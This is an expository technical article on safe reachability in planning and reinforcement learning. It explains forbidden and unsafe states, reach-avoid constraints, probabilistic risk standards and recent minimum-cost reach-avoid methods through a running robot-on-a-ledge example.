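# Safe reachability: planning around forbidden states, and what to do when they block the goal

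## Planning towards a goal with states that must be avoided

Safe reachability is the problem of getting an agent to a goal without letting it pass through forbidden states. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a program with permission to delete files, or a controller in a chemical plant. Researchers study the problem in automated planning (the branch of AI that works out courses of action in advance), control engineering and reinforcement learning, sometimes using different terms. In ordinary planning, an agent fails only if it doesn't reach the goal. When some states are forbidden, it also fails if it enters one of them, and avoiding one failure can cause the other. For example, an agent that never moves will usually do no harm, but it won't reach the goal.

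### The robot on the ledge

A robot on a ledge above a river has to reach a gate by one of three routes. The first is a long, harmless detour. The second is a slippery bridge that takes two moves, one from the ledge to the middle of the bridge and one from the middle to the gate. Moving onto the bridge or taking any action on it, including waiting and turning back, carries a 5% chance of falling into the river. The robot cannot get out of the river, so a fall ends the run. The third route crosses a flower bed and is certain to crush the flowers, which is a real harm but a much smaller one than a robot in the river. The river and the flower bed are both forbidden.

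The chance of crossing the bridge without falling is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance of a fall is 9.75%. A robot that walks to the middle and then turns back has the same 9.75% chance of falling and ends up where it started. Pausing once in the middle before going on raises the chance of a fall to about 14.3%.

The example has three cases, which differ in whether the detour is open and in what happens if the robot stays on the ledge.

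| Option | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | open, harmless | closed | closed |
| Bridge | 5% chance of a fall at each action | same | same |
| Flower bed | certain, lesser harm | same | same |
| Waiting on the ledge | harmless | harmless | the ledge collapses into the river with the robot on it |

Case A is easy to solve with a map. In case B, the robot can avoid all harm only by giving up on reaching the gate. In case C, all three available options cause harm, and doing nothing is the worst. People disagree about what the robot should do in B and C, and their arguments are hard to follow without some vocabulary.

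### States, actions, paths and policies

A state is a full description of the situation in the planner's model, such as the robot being on the ledge, in the middle of the bridge, or in the river. An action takes the agent from one state to another. In the graduate textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) define a classical planning problem by a system of states and actions, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. Carrying it out from the initial state produces a path, which is a sequence of states linked by those actions. The plan solves the problem if the path ends in a goal state.

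That definition doesn't restrict the states between the start and the goal, so a path through the flower bed solves the problem as well as any other. To rule out such paths, we add a set of forbidden states, which the agent must never enter. The agent must then reach the goal without entering a forbidden state on the way, a requirement the field calls reach-avoid.

A forbidden state is not always a dead end, which is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The river is both forbidden and a dead end. The flower bed is forbidden but not a dead end, because the gate lies just beyond it. The middle of the bridge is neither, but every action available there carries some risk. Such states are called "unsafe".

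The difficulty of reaching the goal while avoiding forbidden states depends on what the planner assumes about the outcomes of actions. In a deterministic model, each action has exactly one outcome in each state, so the planner can simply delete the forbidden states from the map and search for a path through what remains. The resulting plan can still be unsafe if the model is wrong. For example, if a bridge might collapse but always holds in the model, deleting the forbidden states won't remove it, and a planner that prefers short paths will choose it over the detour.

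A nondeterministic model gives each action a set of possible next states, without probabilities. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) uses the example of a harbour where the action "park" may put an item in either of two parking areas, or in a transit area if both are full. Nau leaves probabilities out because they may not be available, and because one may want a guarantee that covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. On the ledge, the first move onto the bridge leads to the set {middle of the bridge, river}. This shows that the move could end in the river but not how likely that is, so a bridge that failed once in a million crossings would get the same description.

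A probabilistic model also gives the probability of each outcome, such as 0.95 for reaching the middle of the bridge and 0.05 for ending up in the river. A planner needs these probabilities to compare a small risk of a large harm with the certainty of a small one.

When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed list of actions is not enough, because the agent has to respond to what actually happened. It needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state the agent may reach. Some sensible instructions can't be expressed this way. In Nau's example, a robot is told to try a door twice and then go elsewhere. The world looks the same after each failure because the door is still shut, but the robot should try again after the first and leave after the second. A policy that chooses actions based on the history so far, rather than only the current state, can handle this.

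The standard probabilistic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has sets of states and actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a cost or reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Ghallab and his co-authors point out that this is a property of the model rather than of the world, because the modeller can include any relevant part of the past in the state. For example, if a robot's state includes the number of failed attempts at the door, the robot needs only an ordinary policy.

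Planning starts from a model of this kind, but reinforcement learning often has to work without one. The agent acts, observes the next state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In the standard account, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) follows, the agent does not know at first which actions bring reward and has to explore to find out. This is a poor way to learn about bridges on the ledge, because a learner that does not know the 5% chance of falling has to estimate it from falls, which happen on average once in twenty actions. Ghallab and colleagues note that trial and error in the real world is very costly, and unfeasible in critical domains, so in practice reinforcement learning requires a simulator.

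Penalizing a forbidden state also differs from prohibiting it, because the agent can accept some risk of entering the state in exchange for a shorter path. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a maze in which the agent receives −1 per time step, to encourage the shortest path, and elsewhere mentions a penalty of −10 for failing to stop at an obstacle. Suppose a designer applies those figures to the ledge, with −10 for entering the river. Crossing the bridge takes 1.95 moves on average (5% of attempts end after the first) and incurs 0.0975 × 10 in expected penalties, for a total of about −2.93. A safe detour of three moves scores −3. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore takes the bridge, even in case A, where nothing forces it to. The penalty needed to make it choose the detour grows with the detour's length, and a ten-move detour requires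 a penalty of at least 83.

### Weld and Etzioni's two kinds of constraint

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that a planner should treat harm as forbidden, rather than as a penalty to weigh against other considerations. They started from the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which bars a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. They asked planning researchers how to formalize harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goal and the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself.

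In one of their own everyday examples, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Weld and Etzioni preferred an agent that stops once it finds a plan that achieves the goal and keeps its constraints. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks world states from better to worse, but objected that this turns planning into optimization, and in the worst case the agent must examine every plan to find the best one. Constraints of this kind express less than a utility function, but they fit easily into existing planning algorithms.

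The stricter of their two constraints is dont-disturb. Let C be a condition, W₀ the initial state of the world, and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action of a plan with n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that holds in W₀ also holds in each of W₁, …, Wₙ. For the disk, C might be "the file exists or has a copy on tape". The constraint forbids every state in which an instance of C that held in W₀ is false, so the forbidden states depend on W₀. For example, if C requires a user's files to be unreadable to others, and one of them is already readable in W₀, the agent must not expose any more of them but does not have to fix that one.

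The restore constraint is weaker than dont-disturb because it applies only at the end. An agent may decompress files to search them if it compresses them again before it finishes. A dont-disturb constraint also takes priority over the goal, so the agent should refuse a request to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable files. The goal takes priority over a restore constraint, so the agent should still carry out an order if the only way to do it leaves one file uncompressed.

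The planner builds its plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each effect with each dont-disturb constraint and computes any conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. It can respond to such a threat in four ways. It can "disavow" the threat if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing. If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, it can "confront" the threat by making sure the condition is false when the action takes place. For example, if the robot crushes flowers only when it carries a load, it can put the load down first. It can "evade" the threat by making the constraint true in some other way. If none of these works, it must "refuse" the action and look for another.

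If a plan would delete the file paper.tex, the planner cannot disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, and cannot confront it, because deletion removes the file unconditionally. It can evade the harm by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it has to refuse the deletion and find space elsewhere.

Each check is quick, taking time that grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The time for the whole search is harder to bound. Rejecting actions removes branches, which may speed up the planner, but it may also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever.

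For restore constraints, the planner works in two phases. It first finds a plan that achieves the goal and respects every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring the restore constraints. It then adds clean-up goals and abandons any it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni recognized that the first phase may choose a plan whose effects the second cannot undo, even when a better plan exists. In case A of the ledge example, if a designer classes the flowers under restore, the first phase may choose the flower bed although the detour is open, and the second phase cannot uncrush the flowers. Letting the planner revise its first choice would fix this, but could lead to an exhaustive search. Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, which they attributed partly to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

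So the designer should put the flowers under dont-disturb, like the river, and the planner will then reject the route through the flower bed in case A. The bridge is harder to handle because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Their model therefore can't represent a 5% chance of a fall. If the designer lists the fall as an effect, the planner rejects the bridge just as it would reject a leap into the river; if the designer leaves it out, the planner detects no threat. The dont-disturb constraints also aren't ranked, so crushing the flowers counts as much as drowning the robot. Weld and Etzioni left open whether a planner could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory.

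Later work has answered some of their questions differently. To formalize harm, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for keeping the ability to do future tasks, so the designer doesn't have to list every condition the agent must leave alone. Crushing the flowers then reduces the robot's reward if a later task might need them. The strict ranking of safety over goals, by contrast, is still used. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) gives a language model that plans for a robot much the same instructions as the 1994 planner followed. If the most direct route would break a rule, the model must find a safe route to the goal, and if no safe outcome is possible, it must report that the task is infeasible.

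The fourth question, about harm through inaction, went largely unanswered. Weld and Etzioni sketched a "vigilant" agent that would also enforce constraints on other people's behaviour, but gave reasons to distrust it. The agent would not know what those people were trying to do, would probably annoy them extremely, and might neglect useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Thirty years later, *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system for directing many robots with large pretrained models, adapted Asimov's laws for its robots but removed the words "through inaction". It cited the robots' limited agency and the risk of biasing them towards inaction.

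In case C, however, the 1994 framework loses a convenient property. Weld and Etzioni could guarantee that no set of dont-disturb constraints is contradictory, because a plan with no actions satisfies all of them if the agent is the only source of change. But in case C the ledge collapses even if the robot does nothing, and the robot drowns in the river.

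## What makes a state, a path or a policy safe

A path is safe if it contains no forbidden state. A policy is safe from a given state if every path it could produce from that state is safe. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it.

The robot crosses the bridge without slipping in 90.25% of attempts, and each of those crossings is a safe path. The policy of crossing the bridge is still unsafe, because some of its paths end in the river. The ledge is a safe state in cases A and B, even though the robot could choose to cross from there, because it could also choose to stay.

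The middle of the bridge is permitted but unsafe. Every action there can end in the river, so no policy can guarantee that the robot stays out of it. Some papers call the forbidden states "unsafe", which leaves no word for permitted states like this one.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, express these definitions as a number for each state. Their model is nondeterministic, and T(s, a) stands for the set of possible next states after action a in state s. The value of a state is

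V(s) = 1, if s is forbidden;

V(s) = min over actions a of [max over next states s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′)], otherwise.

The maximum is taken over outcomes because a guarantee must hold even in the worst case, and the minimum is taken over actions because the agent chooses the action. A state with value 0 is safe and a state with value 1 is unsafe.

In the ledge example, the river and the flower bed have value 1 because they are forbidden. In the middle of the bridge, every action can lead to the river, so the maximum for each action is 1, and the minimum over the actions is also 1. In case B, stepping onto the bridge or into the flower bed scores 1, while waiting leads back to the ledge, so the equation alone allows the ledge a value of either 0 or 1. The correct value is 0. Schmalz and Jain get it by starting every permitted state at 0 and working outwards from the forbidden states, raising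 a value only when the equation requires it. In case C, waiting leads to the river, so every action scores 1 and the ledge, where the robot starts, is unsafe.

Schmalz and Jain want these values for testing learned policies, to help identify which decision was the mistake. If a robot slips while leaving the middle of the bridge, its last action wasn't the mistake, because no other action there would have ruled out a fall. They define a fault as a safe state paired with the policy's action in that state, when the action may lead to an unsafe state. In case A, stepping onto the bridge is a fault. In case C the robot can't commit a fault, because it never starts from a safe state. The value doesn't help the robot choose between the three options in case C, because all three have a value of 1.

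### Avoiding harm for ever and reaching the goal

A state can be safe even if no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal safely from it. In case B, the robot can avoid forbidden states forever by waiting on the ledge, so the ledge passes the avoidance test. It fails the reach-avoid test because no policy is guaranteed to get the robot to the gate without harm.

Reach-avoid requires the agent to avoid forbidden states only until it reaches the goal. If the goal is to fly over a marker, a plane satisfies reach-avoid even if it then has too little fuel to land and crashes. Schmalz and Jain prevent this by giving every goal state an action that leads back to the same state, so that an agent that has arrived can stay there.

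Reach-avoid combines a safety property with a liveness property. Leslie Lamport brought both terms into computer science in 1977 for proving programs correct. A property here is a set of allowed infinite sequences of states (if a run ends, we repeat its last state forever). A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any sequence that violates it starts with a finite part, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For the property "never enter the river", the sequence (ledge, middle of the bridge, river) is a bad prefix.

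A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it has no bad prefixes. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, a set of university lecture slides, writes this as

for every σ in Σ\*, there is a ρ in Σ^ω such that σρ is in L,

where L is the property, Σ\* contains all finite sequences and Σ^ω all infinite ones. However a run has gone so far, some continuation would satisfy L. "The robot eventually reaches the gate" is a liveness property, because a robot that has waited for a year may still set off tomorrow. Oddly, the same is true of a robot in the river. The definition accepts any continuation that someone could write down, including one in which the robot is suddenly at the gate, whether or not the robot's model allows it. So a dead end is not a bad prefix for "eventually reach the gate", although the planner knows that the robot will never get there.

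Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For reach-avoid, the safety property is "no forbidden state before the first visit to the gate" and the liveness property is "the gate, eventually". In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), they carried out this split on properties specified by a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. To prove the safety part, one finds a condition that excludes the forbidden states and shows that every step preserves it. To prove the liveness part, one shows that the agent keeps making progress and can't do so for ever without arriving.

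According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Case C is an exception, as it was for Weld and Etzioni's constraints, and so are deadlines. "Reach the gate within ten moves" is a safety property, though it sounds like a liveness property, because ten moves without reaching the gate form a bad prefix. A robot that keeps waiting will violate it.

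Suppose the detour in case A ends at a gate with a sticky latch that may or may not open on each attempt, and the robot's policy is to keep trying. The latch could stay shut forever, so strictly speaking the policy is not guaranteed to reach the goal "eventually". Planners usually exclude this possibility by assuming fairness. In Schmalz and Jain's version, if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each of its possible outcomes occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption the latch opens at some point, and the policy counts as a solution. The assumption is reasonable if every attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, because the probability that all attempts fail shrinks towards zero as their number grows. If the latch has rusted shut, the assumption is false, and the robot will keep trying without ever reaching the goal.

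Fairness doesn't make the bridge safer, since one bad outcome is enough for a fall. But Schmalz and Jain use it to turn an avoidance problem into a goal-reaching problem. They add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action in every permitted state, and turn each forbidden state into a trap that the agent can't leave. A policy that always avoids the forbidden states keeps taking actions that might lead to the artificial goal, and by fairness one of them eventually does. A policy that might enter a forbidden state isn't guaranteed to reach the goal, because it might get stuck. Planners designed only to reach goals can therefore solve avoidance problems.

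### Four standards when outcomes have probabilities

When the model includes probabilities, a designer can require something weaker than a guarantee against every possible outcome. Four standards are common. In case B, waiting on the ledge satisfies all four, but crossing the bridge does not.

| Standard | What the policy must satisfy | Does crossing the bridge pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain avoidance | no possible path enters a forbidden state | no |
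| Avoidance with probability 1 | the probability of entering a forbidden state is 0 | no |
| Risk threshold δ | the probability of entering a forbidden state is at most δ | if δ is at least 9.75% |
| Limit ξ on expected cost | the average total cost is at most ξ | if 0.0975 × the cost of a fall is at most ξ |

Avoiding forbidden states with certainty is equivalent to avoiding them with probability 1 if the model has finitely many states and every listed outcome has a positive probability. Any path into a forbidden state then takes finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the path has positive probability. The equivalence doesn't hold for reaching goals. A latch that opens with probability 1/2 on each attempt eventually opens with probability 1, though it is possible that it never opens. The equivalence can also fail for forbidden states when states are continuous. If random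 gusts push a drone around, the probability that it lands on one exact point is usually 0, though it could land there.

A requirement that holds with probability 1 can limit an agent's total safety cost as well as rule out forbidden states. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the total to stay within a fixed limit in every run, except for a set of runs with probability 0. This is much stricter than limiting the average cost, because a run with a low total can't make up for one that exceeds the limit. The agent's state includes an extra variable for the constraint, so its policy can depend on that variable as well as on where the agent is.

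A risk threshold allows some probability of harm. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) use a version called p-safety, which requires the probability of hitting a forbidden state before the target to stay below p. To compute this probability, they multiply the expected number of visits to each permitted state by the probability of going from there to a forbidden state in one step, then add the results. A robot that crosses the bridge acts once from the ledge and, on average, 0.95 times from the middle. Each action has a 5% chance of a fall, so the risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75%, as before.

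In case B, waiting gives the lowest possible risk, 0, and crossing gives the highest possible probability of reaching the gate without harm, 0.95², or 0.9025. No policy achieves both. If the designer sets the risk threshold at 5%, always crossing is too dangerous, because its risk is 9.75%. But a robot that may choose at random can cross with probability 0.05/0.0975, about 51%, and otherwise stay on the ledge. Its overall risk is then exactly 5%, and it reaches the gate about 46% of the time. Wisniewski and Bujorianu allow such random policies. The designer may not expect that, under a 5% threshold, about half of the robots will cross the bridge and face a risk of nearly 10%.

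The limit on expected cost is the most widely used of the four in reinforcement learning. It comes from the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which is an MDP with an additional cost function. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic version as

maximize the expected total reward, subject to E[Σ γ^h c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ,

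where c is the cost of taking action a_h in state s_h at step h, ξ is the limit, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. If c is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1, the left side is the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states.

The expected number of steps in forbidden states is different from the probability of entering one. Suppose a robot averages 0.1 steps per run in a forbidden flower bed. It might enter the bed in 10% of its runs and spend one step there each time, or enter in 1% of its runs and spend ten steps there.

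The two quantities are related in one direction. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

P(at least one visit to a forbidden state) ≤ E[number of visits],

so a designer who wants a risk of at most 5% can get it by limiting expected visits to 0.05. The price is that this also rejects good policies. The robot that tramples the bed for ten steps in a hundredth of its runs has a risk of only 1%, yet it averages twice the permitted number of visits.

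The expected number of visits can depend more on how the designer counts them than on the policy. If the run ends as soon as the robot falls in, it can visit the river at most once, and the expected number of visits on a crossing equals the risk, 0.0975. If the run continues for 100 steps and every step in the river counts, the same crossing averages about 9.7 visits. Discounting lowers the figure. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a visit at the start, and the discounted total can fall well below the actual risk, so only the undiscounted count is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the risk.

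In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) treat limits on expected cost and limits on risk as separate standards. They note that a suitable cost function can guarantee that a policy meets a risk threshold, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Their method constrains a function of the whole trajectory, which can be a sum of costs or a record of whether the agent stayed in the permitted states throughout. They used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions. Another way to make expected cost match risk is to add a flag to the state that switches on when the agent first enters a forbidden state, and to assign a cost of 1 only at that moment. The average cost per run is then the fraction of runs in which the agent entered a forbidden state.

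Expected cost remains popular largely because it is convenient. Costs add up over a run just as rewards do, so when both use the same discount factor, an algorithm can combine them into a single reward, r − λc, and apply ordinary reinforcement learning, as Wachi and colleagues explain. The weight λ acts like the fixed penalty for falling into the river, except that the algorithm can adjust it until the policy meets the limit. Risk thresholds are harder to handle, and most of the work in the survey either approximates them or makes strong assumptions about how the world behaves. Expected cost can also weight harms differently, for example 1 for the flowers and 20 for the river, whereas a risk threshold on a single set of forbidden states treats all of those states alike.

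### Continuous motion and the worst moment

The distinction between a forbidden state and an unsafe one also applies to cars and drones, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 56.25 metres at 30 metres per second. If it is 50 metres from the wall at that speed, its state is not yet forbidden, but it is unsafe because the car will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

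The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays within the permitted region for ever. For the car, it contains every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least v²/16. Every other state on the road is permitted but unsafe, like the middle of the bridge. This definition assumes that the driver controls the trajectory completely. If the road may be icy, a state is safe only if some policy keeps the car from hitting the wall however the ice affects it. Control engineers treat this as a game between the controller and the disturbance.

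Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the equations it uses, also measures how safe a state is. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the forbidden region and zero or negative outside it. A trajectory's score is the largest value h takes along it, and a state's value is the lowest score any policy can achieve from there. For the car, h could be its distance past the face of the wall, counted as negative before the car reaches it. A car 60 metres away at 30 metres per second can stop with 3.75 metres to spare, so the state's value is −3.75. From 50 metres at the same speed, even the best policy takes the car 6.25 metres past the face, so the value is +6.25.

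Scoring a path by its worst moment prevents safe stretches from offsetting unsafe ones. If the score were an average, a driver could make up for one second inside a wall with an hour on the open road.

To include the goal, the designer adds a second function g, which is zero or negative at the goal and positive elsewhere. The reach-avoid value of a policy is

V(x₀) = min over T of max{ g(x_T), max over t ≤ T of h(x_t) },

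where x_t is the state at time t. For each possible arrival time T, the formula takes the worse of two numbers, how far the agent is from the goal at T and how deep it has been in the forbidden region up to then. It then picks the best T. The value is zero or less exactly when the agent reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state on the way.

Engineers traditionally compute such values on a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical. With 100 grid points for each variable, a car with two variables needs ten thousand points and an aircraft with six needs a trillion. Reinforcement learning offers a way round the grid, because the reach-avoid value satisfies a recursion,

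V(x_t) = max{ h(x_t), min{ g(x_t), V(x_{t+1}) } },

which resembles the one that ordinary reinforcement learning uses for rewards. In this form, however, repeated updates need not converge. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a time-discounted version in which each update brings any two estimates closer together by a fixed factor, so that learning settles on one answer. A learned value is still an approximation, so the paper's guarantees rely on a supervisor that treats the learned policy as untrusted.

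### Learning to reach the goal safely at the lowest cost

If several policies reach the goal without harm, the designer will usually want the one that uses the least fuel or battery power. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) argued that existing methods were solving a different problem. Some combined the reward for arriving and the penalty for energy use in a sum with fixed weights, but the policy that maximises this sum may not be the one that arrives safely using the least energy. Others treated energy use as a CMDP constraint, which needs a limit chosen in advance. If the limit is too low, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too high, the agent can use more energy than it needs.

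Their method, RC-PPO, adds two variables to the state x. The flag y starts at −1 and switches permanently to +1 if the agent enters a forbidden state. The budget z starts at z₀ and falls by the cost of each action. They then define a new goal function,

ĝ(x, y, z) = max{ g(x), C·y, −z },

where C is a positive constant. The maximum is zero or less only if all three terms are, which means that the agent is at the goal, has never entered a forbidden state and has not overspent. The whole problem is now to reach a state where ĝ ≤ 0, starting with the smallest budget that makes this possible. If the only harmless route is a detour of three moves that cost one unit each, a budget of 2 fails and a budget of 3 succeeds, so the lowest cost is 3.

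RC-PPO trains in two phases. It first uses a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn a policy that takes the budget as an input, training on many random starting budgets. It then searches for the smallest starting budget for which the learned value is zero or less.

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks with added goals and forbidden regions: swinging up a pendulum, moving a point robot to a target, controlling a hopping robot and a running one, flying a quadrotor through wind in a city, and flying a fixed-wing aircraft. They measured the reach rate, the share of runs that get to the goal without entering a forbidden state. When the other methods received a reward only on arrival, RC-PPO had the highest reach rate on every task. When the other methods were also rewarded for getting closer, RC-PPO's reach rate was comparable to the best of them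 and its cumulative cost was up to 57% lower. On the pendulum task, it learned to swing back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but lowered the cumulative cost. The quadrotor saved energy by moving downwind at first and arriving sooner.

To check whether the other methods had been given bad weights, So and colleagues ran an extensive search over the weights for ordinary PPO. RC-PPO outperformed every trade-off between cost and reach rate that the search found. They also constructed a simple problem and proved that no setting of the CMDP version gives the best policy for it.

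RC-PPO has two limitations that matter in the ledge example. Its theory assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, so it doesn't cover a bridge with a 5% chance of a fall, although RC-PPO still had the lowest cost in tests with added noise. It also makes safety part of the goal, so two policies that both fail to reach the goal can get the same value even if only one of them enters a forbidden state. In case B, where there is no harmless route to the gate, a method like this may give waiting on the ledge the same value as jumping into the river.

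Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to uncertain outcomes. They require a probability of at least p, rather than certainty, that the agent reaches the goal without first entering a forbidden state. The p-reach-avoid set consists of the states from which some policy meets this requirement. In case B, the ledge is in the set for p = 0.9 but not for p = 0.95.

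The exact probability is usually too hard to compute, so Pan and colleagues work with a reach-avoid probability certificate, a function that is never higher than the true probability for a given policy. If the certificate is at least p, then so is the probability. The simplest version they discuss comes from earlier work. It is 1 at the goal, 0 in forbidden states, and everywhere else

v(x) = γ E[v(x′)],

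where x′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. For a robot crossing the bridge with γ = 0.99, this gives 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 in the middle and 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9405, or about 0.885, on the ledge. The true figure is 0.9025, so the certificate is slightly pessimistic, as it should be.

This version is hard to learn from, because the agent gets no useful signal until it happens to reach the goal. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed another,

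V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ E[V(x′)] } },

which has the same shape as the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion but averages over the possible next states. Here h is M in forbidden states and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M, while g is −M at the goal and positive elsewhere. The designer can make g vary with the distance from the goal, which tells the agent something long before it arrives. They proved that whenever V(x) is negative, the probability of reaching the goal without harm is at least −V(x)/M.

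On the bridge, with M = 1 and γ = 0.99, V is −1 at the gate and +1 in the river. In the middle it is 0.99 × (0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1) = −0.891, and on the ledge it is about −0.788. The certificate therefore guarantees only 78.8%, compared with 90.25%. Most of the gap comes from counting a fall as +1, where the simpler certificate counted it as 0. The theorem also gives no guarantee when V is zero or positive, as on a one-step bridge with a 40% chance of success. Pan and colleagues list as a limitation that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

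Discounting lowers the certificate more on long routes. A detour of 200 moves that never fails gets a certificate of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, although its true probability is 1. The RAPCPO algorithm corrects for this by dividing −V/M by the average discount on successful runs, which gives 1 for the detour and about 0.804 for the bridge. The corrected number is not claimed as a certified bound. RAPCPO uses it to guide learning, so the policies it produces do not come with the theorem's guarantee. Where the corrected estimate is at least p, the algorithm reduces cost as well as improving the chance of success. Elsewhere it concentrates on the chance of success.

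Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO with p = 0.5 on simulated tasks, three with predictable outcomes and two (the hopping and running robots) with 10% random noise in the actions. In a comparison with equal training on two of the predictable tasks, RAPCPO had higher reach rates than RC-PPO, with 78.49% against 62.29% for the point robot and 88.67% against 73.98% for the fixed-wing aircraft. RC-PPO did better with twice as much training, which it was given in the main cost comparisons. On both noisy tasks, RAPCPO had lower costs and higher reach rates than all the other methods.

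Much of the improvement comes from the new recursion. In a separate comparison that kept the training and the correction for discounting the same, replacing the simpler certificate with the new recursion raised the hopping robot's reach rate from 32.18% to 94.34% and the running robot's from 43.87% to 79.86%.

The choice of p also changed what the hopping robot learned. With p = 0 it hardly moved, so it incurred almost no cost but rarely reached the goal. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates at a moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain. Even at the better reach rates, a substantial share of runs failed, about one in five for the point robot, and the reach rate doesn't distinguish runs that ended in a forbidden state from those that simply never arrived.

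## How safety labels carry over from short paths to longer ones

Planners build long paths out of short ones, so it saves work if the label on a short path still holds for the longer paths that contain it. The label "unsafe" carries over, because if a path has entered the river, so has every path that begins with it. A safe path can have an unsafe extension, so the label "safe" does not carry over. For example, (ledge, middle of the bridge) is safe, but its extension (ledge, middle of the bridge, river) is not.

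For any safety property, not only a list of forbidden states, no continuation can repair a bad prefix, so every prefix of a safe path is safe. A planner can therefore discard an unsafe path and all its extensions without checking the extensions, but it has to check every step it adds to a safe path.

### Joining two safe paths

Suppose the safety rule concerns single states, as it does when the designer lists the forbidden ones. Let (s₀, …, sₘ) and (sₘ, …, sₙ) be two safe paths, the second starting where the first ends. Every state of the joined path (s₀, …, sₙ) belongs to one of the two pieces, and neither piece contains a forbidden state, so the joined path doesn't either. The same argument works for any number of pieces, so a planner can store safe routes between landmarks and chain them without checking them again.

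However, two short paths can be joined only if the system can follow one with the other. If a car's state records only its position, one path may end at 30 metres per second at the same point where another starts from a standstill, and the car can't switch from the first to the second there.

The proof also fails for rules that depend on a path's history. Suppose we record a car's position in metres once a second and limit its acceleration and braking to 2 metres per second squared. We can compute the acceleration from three successive positions as s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}. The car moves at a steady 4 metres per second on the path (0, 4, 8) and is parked on the path (8, 8, 8), so its acceleration is 0 on both. But the joined path (0, 4, 8, 8, 8) contains the positions (4, 8, 8) across the join, where the acceleration is 8 − 16 + 4 = −4, twice the braking limit.

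A planner can deal with this by checking the stretches that straddle the join. If the rule tests k + 1 states in a row and the pieces share one state, there are at most k − 1 such stretches. An acceleration limit (k = 2) leaves one to check, and a speed limit (k = 1) leaves none. Alternatively, the planner can join two paths only if the last k states of one are the first k states of the other. Every stretch of k + 1 states then lies inside one of the pieces, so the joined path is safe.

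### Rules about the last few states

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, studied rules that limit speed, acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and so on. If positions are Δτ seconds apart, the k-th discrete derivative at time t is

∂ᵏ = (1/Δτᵏ) Σ (−1)ⁱ C(k, i) s_{t−i}, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. A rule has order k if k is the highest derivative it mentions, so a speed limit has order 1 and an acceleration limit has order 2.

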